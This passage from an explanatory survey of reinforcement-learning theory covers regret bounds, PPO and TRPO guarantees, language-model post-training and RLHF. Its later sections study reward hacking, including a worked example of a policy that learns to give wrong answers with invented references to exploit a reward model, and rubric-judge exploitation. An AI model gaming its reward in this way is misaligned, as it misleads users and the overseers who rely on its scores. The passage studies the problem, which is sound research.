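| PPO | 96 |
| DQN | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
| GORP | 26 |

SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. On tasks that both algorithms solved, the rank correlation between SQIRL's and PPO's training steps was 0.83, compared with 0.48 between PPO's and DQN's. But Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues searched for values of k and m that worked for each task, so SQIRL had more tuning than the other two. The correlations also compare algorithms with each other and don't test a computed bound.

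The bound for SQIRL is too large to explain why the experiments needed so few steps. Besides an exponential term, it contains H³ × d, where H is the episode length and d measures the complexity of the function class. For a neural network, d is at least roughly the number of parameters. With a million parameters and 50-step episodes, H³ × d alone is more than 10^11 steps, while the experiments used five million. The theorem may give the right reason for the success, but nobody could have used it to predict that five million steps would be enough.

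### Images, language models and newer tests

The input a network receives can matter more than the structure of the task. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, trained DQN on small grid worlds and on versions of the video games Freeway and Breakout with millions of states. In each task, the agent received either an image or a list of numbers describing the same state. The effective horizon is the same for both inputs, but the regret often differed considerably. Images made learning harder in the simple grid worlds and easier in Freeway and Breakout.

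A linear model that used the effective horizon, two other tabular measures, the type of game and the type of input explained only 9% of the variation in regret. A separate model for each type of input explained 60% when the input was a list of numbers and 30% when it was an image. An experiment with PPO gave similar results.

This finding does not contradict the BRIDGE results. Conserva and colleagues predicted total regret over at most 600,000 steps, whereas the BRIDGE study predicted how many steps an agent needed to find an optimal policy, and did not test different inputs for the same task. But the finding means the correlation of 0.81 may not hold for other networks and inputs. Both groups tested DQN and PPO, which date from the 2010s. No comparable test of newer agents appears to have been published.

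He, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* that the random-policy property always holds for language models solving maths problems. A response scores 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so a token's value under a random policy is the probability that random tokens after it will complete a correct response. Choosing the token with the highest value therefore always keeps a correct answer possible, if one exists. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan had already proved the property for all deterministic tasks that give a reward only for reaching a goal.

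The result does not make these values easy to estimate. If a random continuation succeeds with probability p, the number of episodes GORP needs to choose each action is proportional to 1/p. The 50-step lock also has the property, yet random exploration has practically no chance of succeeding there. Random tokens almost never form a correct solution, so ROVER, the practical algorithm of He and colleagues, starts from a pretrained model and generates responses with it. ROVER raised first-attempt accuracy on competition problems by 8.2 points over existing methods, but this gain depends on a starting policy much better than random play.

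### Horizon-free bounds

Researchers have also studied whether longer tasks must be harder for algorithms that explore systematically. When the reward per step is at most 1, UCBVI's regret is about √(HSAT) after T steps. Over K episodes, T = KH, so this equals H√(SAK). The factor H appears because longer episodes can yield more total reward. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, as in a game that the agent either wins or loses, the main term shrinks to √(SAK), which does not depend on the horizon. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019) gives a bound in which the horizon appears only in logarithmic factors and in terms that don't grow with the number of episodes.

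Theorists then tried to remove the horizon completely. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) achieved this with an algorithm whose regret is about √(S⁹A³K). Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, reduced it to about

√(SAK) + S⁸A³

ignoring logarithms of S, A, K and 1/δ. The first term matches the lower bound for a one-step problem with S different situations. With enough episodes, a task of a million steps therefore has the same regret bound as a task of one step.

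The main difficulty is that a state's value depends on how many steps remain, so there are H value functions to estimate from the same data. Requiring all the estimates to be accurate at once usually adds a factor of log H. But with non-negative rewards, values can only fall as time runs out. In a corridor of five cells, if each value is rounded down to a multiple of 0.1, the list of five values can change at most 50 times, even over a billion steps. The proof can therefore cover a limited number of rounded lists instead of H functions. Simple rounding can make the values look more variable than they are, so Zhou and colleagues treat values close to the average separately.

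The second term makes this bound useless for most practical purposes. With five states and two actions, S⁸A³ is about 3 million, so the bound exceeds the largest possible regret for at least the first 3 million episodes. With 100 states and 10 actions, it is 10^19. An earlier bound that depends on the horizon has a second term of only S²A log H, which is about 1.4 million for the larger task even with million-step episodes. Removing the last logarithm is an important theoretical result, but the earlier bound is far better for any task of realistic size.

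Horizon-free bounds are also stated in episodes, each of which still takes H steps. A thousand episodes of 10,000 steps make 10 million steps. A fast simulator can run these quickly, but a robot taking one step per second would need almost four months. The bounds also hold only if the transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode. If they can differ at each step, the agent has more to learn in a longer episode, and a factor of about √H is unavoidable in general.

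For agents that act over thousands of steps, the number of states is usually the larger problem. The bounds hold S fixed as H grows, but for a language model each extra token multiplies the number of possible states, so the bound grows exponentially with the length of the response. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) replaces the number of states with the number of features. This helps only if the task is a linear MDP with known features, a demanding assumption that LSVI-UCB also requires.

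Experiments also show that long tasks remain hard for current methods. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compares nine offline methods on a robot task with a long horizon. With the smaller dataset, all nine scored 0 out of 100. With ten times as much data, six still averaged 0. The best method, which shortens the horizon, averaged 16, and almost all of that came from one of the five versions of the task.

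## Policy-gradient guarantees and language-model training

PPO, one of the two algorithms in the BRIDGE tests, is a policy-gradient method. Such methods run the current policy, then change the network's parameters in the direction that should raise the expected return. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. The best-known guarantee for these methods is that no update makes the policy worse. It holds for any class of policies, so it doesn't need realizability, but the policy can still stop improving while it is far from the best.

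### The performance difference lemma

The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, both under the current policy. A positive advantage means that the action is better than what the policy does there on average. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used an identity now known as the performance difference lemma:

return of new policy = return of old policy + expected sum of γ^t × A(s_t, a_t)

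Here A is the advantage under the old policy, but the states and actions come from running the new one. Suppose the corridor robot's old policy is to toss a coin, which earns an average return of 0.237 from cell 2. Moving right then has an advantage of 0.137 in cell 2, 0.203 in cell 3 and 0.313 in cell 4. The new policy, "always go right", visits each cell once, so its return is 0.237 + 0.137 + 0.9 × 0.203 + 0.81 × 0.313 = 0.81, which is correct.

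The learner can't use the lemma directly, because it has no data yet on which states the new policy will visit. Policy-gradient methods therefore maximise a surrogate, which adds up the same advantages over the states that the old policy visited. In the corridor the surrogate predicts 0.68 instead of 0.81, because the coin-tossing robot spends more of its time in cell 2, where the advantage is smallest. The surrogate can also be too high if the new policy acts badly in a state that the old one rarely reached. The surrogate and the true return agree for very small changes to the policy, so a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the true return.

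Kakade and Langford worked out how small the step has to be for one kind of update, conservative policy iteration. At each step of an episode, the new policy follows the old one with probability 1−α and an improved one with probability α. The surrogate correctly accounts for the new policy's first departure from the old, because both policies have visited the same states until then. Errors arise only after a second departure, and the chance of two departures is proportional to α². The gain is proportional to α, so it outweighs the error when α is small.

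Mixing policies is awkward with neural networks because after 1,000 updates the agent may have to store 1,001 networks. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that no existing version of the method keeps its guarantee of improvement at every step when used with function approximation.

### The TRPO bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from mixtures to any new policy:

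return of new policy ≥ surrogate − 4εγ/(1−γ)² × largest KL divergence

In this formula, ε is the size of the largest advantage of any action in any state. The KL divergence measures how much the action probabilities in a state have changed. It is the average, over actions drawn from the old policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the old probability to the new one. If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals the old return. Any policy that raises the right-hand side therefore has a higher return than the old one, provided the advantages are exact.

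At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the KL divergence is 4ε × 0.99/0.01², or 39,600ε. A KL divergence of 0.01 therefore subtracts 396ε from the guaranteed improvement. The surrogate gain is at most ε per step, or 100ε in total, so the bound cannot guarantee that an update of that size improves the policy.

One version of the theorem uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. If γ = 0.99 and the total variation is at most α in every state, the predicted gain is at most 200εα and the penalty is 39,600εα². The gain can exceed the penalty only if α is below about 0.005. A robot that moves right with a probability of 50% could therefore go to at most about 50.5% in one update, and would need at least about 100 updates to reach "always go right". With γ = 0.999, it would need about 1,000.

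### How TRPO and PPO depart from the theorem

Schulman and colleagues recognised that the theorem's penalty makes policy updates too small to be practical. Their algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), replaces the penalty with a limit of 0.01 on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The limit applies to the average over visited states, because enforcing it in every state would be impractical. TRPO also estimates the advantages from sampled episodes, and the theorem does not account for the resulting errors.

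These changes worked well in experiments. TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while a similar method with a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forwards. A version that enforced the limit in every state was feasible only on a small pole-balancing task, where it learned slightly more slowly. TRPO also learned seven Atari games from images, but it beat earlier methods on only some of them, and the results come from one run per game.

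*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that an update that keeps the average KL divergence within δ can lower the return by at most √(2δ)γε/(1−γ)². Here ε is now the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1,400ε. The performance difference lemma already limits the drop to 100ε for any change of policy, so the guarantee is vacuous at TRPO's own setting.

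*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which divides the new probability of each sampled action by the old one and clips this ratio, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.5, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.6. The probability can still rise further, because updates for other states change the same parameters, and once the ratio passes 1.2, the clipped term has no gradient to bring it back. *Mirror Learning* (2022) points out that PPO therefore fails to limit the size of its updates, measured by either KL divergence or the ratio.

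### Measurements of real updates

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tested how closely TRPO and PPO follow the theory on simulated robots. Standard implementations estimate each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs. They compared these estimates with a much more accurate one from ten million pairs. On the simulated humanoid, the two were poorly correlated, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. The correlation weakened as training went on.

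The agents kept improving even though the direction of their updates was mostly noise. This is possible because random errors partly cancel over many small updates. But the theorem's guarantee of improvement at every update doesn't hold when the updates are this noisy.

The theorem also assumes exact advantages, but these algorithms estimate them using a value network. On a walking task, that network fitted its training targets well, but its predictions were off from the true values by about 50%. It was still very useful, since agents trained without one earned little more than a tenth of the reward.

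Early in training, the surrogate rose and fell with the true reward, but later, steps that improved the surrogate often reduced the true reward. Using several orders of magnitude more samples largely fixed this for TRPO. For PPO, update directions that lowered the true reward still appeared consistently, so more data would not be enough to make its updates behave as the theory describes.

Later work suggests that PPO's success has little to do with the theorem. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found that most of its advantage over TRPO came from implementation details. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they found that PPO did just as well without clipping, and that TRPO matched PPO once it used the same implementation details. The survey also cites a study of 250,000 agents, in which much of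 the variation came from how the code scaled observations, set the initial weights and lowered the learning rate.

One such detail is how the code handles a time limit that cuts an episode short. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it balances a pole, and could balance it forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value of its state is 100. If the code treats the time limit as a real ending, it assigns the next state a value of zero, so the target for the last step is 1 instead of 100.

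*Mirror Learning* offers another theoretical justification for PPO. It proves that an idealised version never makes the policy worse if the advantages are exact and the algorithm optimises the policy in each state separately. Under those conditions, the new policy can have a non-negative average advantage in every state. The performance difference lemma then implies that it is at least as good as the old one, however large the step. A neural network can't optimise each state separately, because the same parameters determine its behaviour in every state.

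### A response as a single action

Labs train language models with PPO and with a variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no value network. GRPO generates several responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward to get its advantage, before rescaling. Suppose a correct response gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. If two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each incorrect one has −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

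If each token is treated as an action, a response of 1,000 tokens corresponds to γ of about 0.999, and the factor in the TRPO bound grows to 4 million ε. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) instead states the bound for whole responses and penalizes the largest KL divergence for any prompt. When the whole response is one action, no later states depend on it, so a surrogate with exact averages equals the true expected reward and needs no penalty. Finding good responses is still difficult because the number of possible responses is astronomical.

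A pretrained model makes this much easier. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure its head start by response coverage:

C = the average over prompts of 1 / (the probability that the model gives a best response)

For a single prompt, C is the average number of responses a model must generate to produce a best one, so a smaller C is better. It plays a similar role to the concentrability coefficient in offline learning. If a model has a 5% chance of producing a best response on every prompt, C is 20, no matter how many other responses are possible. Across prompts, C is an average, which the hardest prompts can dominate. A model that is correct every time on 98% of prompts but succeeds only once in 1,000 tries on the rest has a C of about 21.

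Response coverage gives a simple guarantee for Best-of-N, a method that generates N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. The chance that none of them is a best response is at most C/N, so for C = 20, 2,000 responses per prompt are enough for a 99% success rate. If each response has a 5% chance of being a best one on every prompt, 90 are enough, while the model with a few hard prompts needs 693. The guarantee requires a reliable grader and N responses to every prompt, but no training and no assumption about the network.

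One can also train a model to do well over several attempts. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in tabular tasks, learning to maximise the best of K attempts takes about K times as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning. The best strategy uses the results of earlier attempts. Suppose a safe method has a 90% chance of scoring 0.5, and a risky one has a 25% chance of scoring 1. With two attempts, using each method once gives an average best score of 0.5875. Starting with the safe method, and switching to the risky one only if the first attempt succeeds, gives 0.6075. Poiani and colleagues also construct tasks where, with many attempts, adapting in this way raises the score by about 24%.

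### How REINFORCE can lose the best response

Training uses samples from the current policy and is meant to make a single response as good as the best of many. Huang and colleagues prove that under REINFORCE the policy's coverage can become exponentially worse during training, even with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response.

Their example has one prompt and three types of response, and the table shows it for a permitted shortfall ε of 0.001. Each response has a score, and the policy turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so raising one score lowers the probability of every other response. REINFORCE changes each score in proportion to the response's current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which starts at 0.499.

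| Response | Reward | Starting probability | First change in score, per unit of learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 | +0.084 |
| Runner-up | 0.997 | 1/3 | +0.166 |
| Each of 1,000 worthless ones | 0 | 1/2,000 | −0.0002 |

The runner-up's score rises twice as fast as the best response's because the runner-up is twice as common. As its probability grows, so does its lead. The scores of the worthless responses barely fall because each of them is rare. Most of the change therefore comes from the runner-up's rising score, which lowers the probabilities of both the best response and the worthless ones. The average reward rises throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal the problem.

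The best response can't start to catch up until the worthless ones have almost disappeared. By then, the best response is so rare that REINFORCE hardly changes its score. At a learning rate of 0.2, the policy needs at least 4 × 10^25 updates to get within 0.001 of the best reward and stay there. Best-of-N needs six responses on average to find the best one.

This is a worst case, and even then a policy stuck on the runner-up earns 0.997 instead of 1. With ε = 0.01, where the runner-up earns 0.97, the same bound requires only about 16 updates. Huang and colleagues also simulated a version in which the runner-up earns 0.8, and REINFORCE with a weak KL penalty reached 0.99 after 7,364 updates. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for REINFORCE based on the base model's coverage, but it doesn't show that a typical training run will stall.

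### Why a fixed KL penalty doesn't prevent it

Many training recipes reduce the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence between the current policy and the base model. This should keep the policy close to the base model, where the coverage was good. In this example, however, a multiple larger than 3ε/log 4, or about 0.002 for ε = 0.001, would prevent the policy from settling close enough to the best response.

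A penalty this weak has little effect. Moving all the probability to the runner-up gives a KL divergence of log 3, or 1.1, which subtracts about 0.002 from the objective, while the reward rises by almost 0.5. The usual penalty also averages over responses from the current policy, so a response whose probability is close to zero contributes almost nothing to it.

With a penalty, the lower bound that Huang and colleagues prove is weaker but still exponential. It is only about 680 updates for ε = 0.001 but 57 billion for ε = 0.0001. In the latter case, the best response has a probability below one in 10 billion at some point.

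### Resetting the reference policy

The solution that Huang and colleagues propose is to keep changing the policy that the penalty refers to. Their method, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD), repeats two steps:

1. Make the current policy the new reference.
2. Train for a while on the reward minus a strong penalty for moving away from that reference.

Each round allows only a limited change, but the changes add up. If training solved each round's optimization problem exactly, it would multiply the probability of every response by e^(ηr), where r is the reward and a smaller η means a stronger penalty, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. With η = 1, the ratio of the best response's probability to the runner-up's in the example would grow by 0.3% every round, however rare the best response is. Under REINFORCE, that growth would depend on the best response's current probability.

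After t exact rounds, the shortfall is at most log(C)/(ηt), where C is the base model's coverage. For C = 6 and η = 1, about 1,800 rounds are enough to reduce the shortfall to 0.001. The bound grows with the logarithm of C, so a base model with a C of one million would need only about eight times as many rounds.

Real training solves each round only approximately, and the errors accumulate. The main theorem allows for these errors if every round ends very close to the exact solution. For C = 20, η = 1 and a shortfall of 0.1, it requires 37 rounds, each within a KL divergence of about 10^−7 of its target. It then guarantees that, on at least 77% of prompts, every policy during training gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did. Training runs commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round, and the theorem does not show that this is accurate enough.

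Huang and colleagues also bound the number of gradient steps and responses needed by a simplified PPO with resets and no clipping. It needs about CB³/ε³ gradient steps, where B limits the size of the features and of the weights that turn them into rewards. It needs d times as many responses, where d is the number of features. With C = 20, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and 4,000 features, this comes to 20,000 steps and 80 million responses, ignoring constants and logarithms. These numbers are large but feasible, unlike most of the bounds for neural networks in earlier sections.

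These guarantees apply only to softmax-linear policies, in which the features of each response are frozen and training changes only their weights, one per feature. They also require the true reward to be a weighted sum of the same features. Real training changes the features as well. The theory covers only single-turn tasks, in which the model writes one response and receives one reward, so it leaves out agents that use tools or take many turns. It also doesn't model how a response's length and structure affect training.

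A second result covers general policy classes and uses clipping to limit how much a few responses with very large probability ratios can distort an estimate. The number of samples needed therefore depends on the clipping range rather than the largest ratio. The result still requires the KL penalty, and it assumes that the policy class contains the exact solution of every round and that an optimiser can get close to it. The number of samples also grows with the logarithm of the number of policies in the class. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters and the same C and ε, that means about 2 × 10^14 responses.

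It is not yet clear from practice how much resetting the reference policy matters. DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL reset it periodically, and Kimi K1.5 and K2 used the current policy as the reference. Other successful recipes, such as DAPO, have no KL penalty. In the simulation with a runner-up reward of 0.8, APMD reached a reward of 0.99 in 520 steps with the best reset interval and 2,911 with a longer one, while REINFORCE took 7,364. That simulation had 102 possible responses and used exact gradients.

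### Rewards only at the end

A grader usually scores a whole response, so the reward doesn't identify which tokens helped. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues study how much harder learning becomes when an agent receives only the sum of its rewards at the end of each episode. They give an algorithm that needs about C_cov × H³/ε² episodes, where C_cov is the task's coverability, H is the episode length and ε is the allowed gap from optimal performance. The function classes must contain the right value and reward functions, and must be Bellman complete unless transitions are deterministic. Text generation has deterministic transitions, but its coverability can grow exponentially with length.

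Chen and colleagues also prove that an agent that sees only the total reward can need exponentially more episodes to learn. In one family of two-step tasks with known transitions, the reward at each step is a simple function of d features. An agent that sees both rewards needs about d²/ε² episodes, while one that sees only their sum needs a number exponential in d.

This separation applies when a score adds up several separate achievements, such as the parts of a long project. Grading each part could then greatly reduce the number of episodes needed for learning. The separation matters less for a maths problem where only a correct final answer is rewarded, because the earlier steps have no rewards of their own and the final score already contains all the reward information. Chen and colleagues extend their algorithm to feedback that only says which of two episodes was better, and the number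 of episodes needed grows at the same rate.

### Beyond what the base model can already sample

The guarantees based on response coverage are about making good responses more common when the base model already gives them occasionally. They are useless if the coverage coefficient C is as large as 10^12. Whether training can also produce good responses that the base model almost never gives is partly an empirical question. Researchers usually study it with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct.

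In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but that the base models often solved more when both had hundreds. This suggests that training concentrated probability on solutions the base model could already find, and lost some others. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) also describes a rapid loss of diversity during standard training.

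Pass@k can overstate a base model's reasoning ability because some of its correct answers may be lucky guesses. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses include the right one about 23% of the time.

The loss of diversity also depends on the training objective. Poly-EPO scores a set of responses by multiplying their average reward by the variety of their strategies, as judged by another language model. Training can then make a wrong response more likely if its set includes correct responses and varied strategies. Orney and colleagues report pass@k improvements of up to 20% on mathematical tests.

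Other experiments found gains beyond what the base model could do. ProRL trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks, with resets of the reference policy. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in every attempt. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model individual text operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model could then handle longer combinations that it had not seen in training.

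Such results are compatible with the theory, because coverage can change during training. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 10 billion attempts on average, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a reward. If training on easier problems raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model solves the full problem about 35% of the time. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that, in a simplified model of reasoning, direct training takes exponentially many samples, while training in stages of increasing difficulty takes only polynomially many.

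## When the reward itself is learned

Every bound discussed so far measures success by the reward that the algorithm receives. In a board game, that reward is the result people care about, but nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is. Labs therefore often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Even if a theorem guarantees that the resulting policy is near-optimal for the reward model, the policy may get its high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors.

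### Low error with high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) calls this problem an error-regret mismatch. The reward model has low error on the data distribution, but the policy trained on it has large regret, meaning that its true reward is far below the best possible. The main cause is distribution shift, in which training moves the policy away from the data on which the reward model was accurate.

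Suppose a base model gives three types of response to a prompt.

| Type of response | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 49.5% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Vague | 49.5% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, with invented references | 1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is exactly right on 99% of the data, and its average error is 0.01. The base model earns a true reward of 0.59 on average. A policy that maximises the learned reward gives only wrong answers with invented references. Its learned reward is 1 and its true reward is 0, so its regret is 0.8, the largest possible in this example.

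The paper proves that a low enough average error guarantees low regret. In the example, even the rarest type makes up 1% of the data, so an average error below 0.0001 would put the learned reward for every type within 0.01 of the true reward. The best policy for the learned reward would then lose at most 0.02.

However, how low the error has to be depends on the data. The paper also proves that for any fixed average error, some realistic data distributions allow a large regret. If the average error is one in a million, a response that makes up one millionth of the data can still have a completely wrong score. With 10^5,000 possible responses, at least one has a share of 10^−5,000 or less, so the calculation above would require an average error below 10^−5,002. Real reward models generalise between similar responses, so this worst case is too pessimistic a prediction. But high accuracy on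 a test set does not by itself show that a policy trained on the reward model will be good.

Similar problems persist when training penalises the policy for moving away from the base model. In the example, with a KL penalty weight of 0.02, the policy still gives the wrong type of answer 99.8% of the time.

### Guarantees for learning from comparisons

Positive results need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers response a to response b with probability

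e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

where r is the true reward. If a is better by 1, people choose it 73% of the time.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show how the reward model's error carries over to a new policy. Ignoring constants,

average error on the new policy's responses ≤ √C × root-mean-square error on the data

Here C is the new policy's probability of a response divided by the base model's, averaged over the new policy's responses. In the example, the root-mean-square error on the data is 0.1. For the policy that gives only wrong answers, C is 100, so the bound is √100 × 0.1 = 1, which equals the error on those answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a bound that also depends on an error on the training data and a factor for how far the policy has moved from that data.

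As in other offline learning, a pessimistic method only needs the data to cover one good policy. But it is hard to calculate how uncertain a large reward model is about each response. Huang, Zhan and colleagues avoid this calculation by maximising the learned reward minus β × C, where β sets the strength of the penalty. This is chi-squared regularisation, because C equals the chi-squared divergence between the two policies up to a constant shift and scaling.

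With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, they prove that the learned policy falls short of a comparison policy by at most about

V × e^(2R) × √(C\* × log(number of policies in the class) / n)

where C\* is the comparison policy's value of C, R is the largest possible reward, and V limits the range of rewards that the policies imply. As with other pessimistic methods, enough data make the learned policy at least nearly as good as the base model. The theorem assumes the Bradley-Terry model, pairs of responses sampled from the base model, and a policy class that contains the exact solution of the penalised problem.

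For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, R = 1, V = 2, C\* = 20 and a shortfall of 0.1, the bound requires about 5 × 10^15 comparisons. If R is 5 and V is 10, it requires over 200 million times as many. When one response is far better than another, almost everyone prefers it, so the comparisons give little information about how much better it is.

Human preferences may not fit any single reward, because people might prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that for general preferences, data covering one good policy is not enough, even if the learner has only two candidate models of the preferences and unlimited comparisons.

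### Chi-squared and KL penalties compared

Moving all the probability onto a response that had a 1% chance makes it 100 times more likely. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 4.6, while C is 100. For a response that had a one-in-a-million chance, the KL divergence is 13.8 and C is a million. A chi-squared penalty therefore discourages large moves onto rare responses much more strongly than a KL penalty does, and the reward model has had little data on those responses.

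The table shows the policies that maximise the penalised reward in the three-response example.

| Penalty weight β | Learned reward with KL | True reward with KL | True reward with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

As the KL penalty weakens, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward collapses, which is called reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. The best chi-squared penalty gives a true reward of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for the best KL penalty, and the chi-squared penalty works over a much wider range of weights. However, it would suppress rare responses just as strongly if they really were the best ones.

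Huang, Zhan and colleagues tested their method, χPO, on summarising online posts with a one-billion-parameter model. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model and has a built-in KL penalty. GPT-4o judged each model's summaries against a baseline. With a standard penalty and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of the time and DPO 55.8%, which is not a clear difference. After four passes, the figures were 48% and 38%. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, they were 52% and 0.5%. χPO therefore helped mainly when the penalty was badly chosen or the model was trained for too long.

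Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, show that the answer also depends on how success is measured. If success means reward minus the penalty, pessimistic learning with a KL penalty needs data covering one good policy, while penalties of the chi-squared type need no coverage condition. But a policy can do well on that measure and still earn much less than the highest possible true reward, because a strong penalty keeps even the best-scoring policy close to the base model.

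A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. Suppose the reward model mistakenly assigns a reward of a million to one response in a trillion. A policy that gives such responses once in 100,000 times raises its average learned reward by 10, at a KL divergence of only about 0.00015, even if its other responses don't improve.

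If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, a KL penalty leads to good outcomes. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which appeared light-tailed, but think the errors are probably not independent of true quality. Limiting the learned reward to a fixed range rules out the failure caused by heavy-tailed errors, but the three-response example shows that over-optimisation can still occur.

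### Tasks with many steps

Small changes in each action can lead to very different states over a long task. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalise changes in how often the agent visits each state and action. They assume that the proxy reward (the one used in training) has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward under a base policy. Measuring gains over that policy in standard deviations, they prove that

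true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1−ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visits. With ρ = 0.9 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63. With χ² = 25, the proxy has to gain more than 2.2 before the bound guarantees any improvement.

They tested this on a simulator of diabetes patients, using a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, stay close to the base policy's actions, and still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

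| Training method | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy with a chi-squared penalty on visits | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The penalty on visits recovered most of the possible improvement here, but much less in a pandemic simulator. In practice, a second network has to estimate the divergence, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the trained policy. Penalties on actions and on visits are equivalent for a language model that writes a single response, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

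### Over-optimisation in language models

Researchers can't measure the true reward of thousands of responses if it means human judgement, so they often use a large reward model as a stand-in. In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues found that the true reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and later stalled or fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how this depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

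√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Optimising far beyond log M therefore brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation.

The experiments testing this prediction used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and much smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain closely fit the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, would raise the gain by only about 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses and didn't train a policy, so they leave out errors that training might introduce.

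Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses deals with the distribution shift more directly. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeating this process reduced over-optimisation, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some over-optimisation always remained.

Labs also use language models as judges, with a list of criteria for each prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models against a weak judge and checked the results with a panel of three stronger ones. Of the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as satisfied, the share that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge, the share didn't rise and stayed between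 15% and 28%. Even then, judges that weren't shown the criteria preferred the original model's responses. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and less concise, so a better judge couldn't make up for what the criteria left out.

### Rewards from tests and proof checkers

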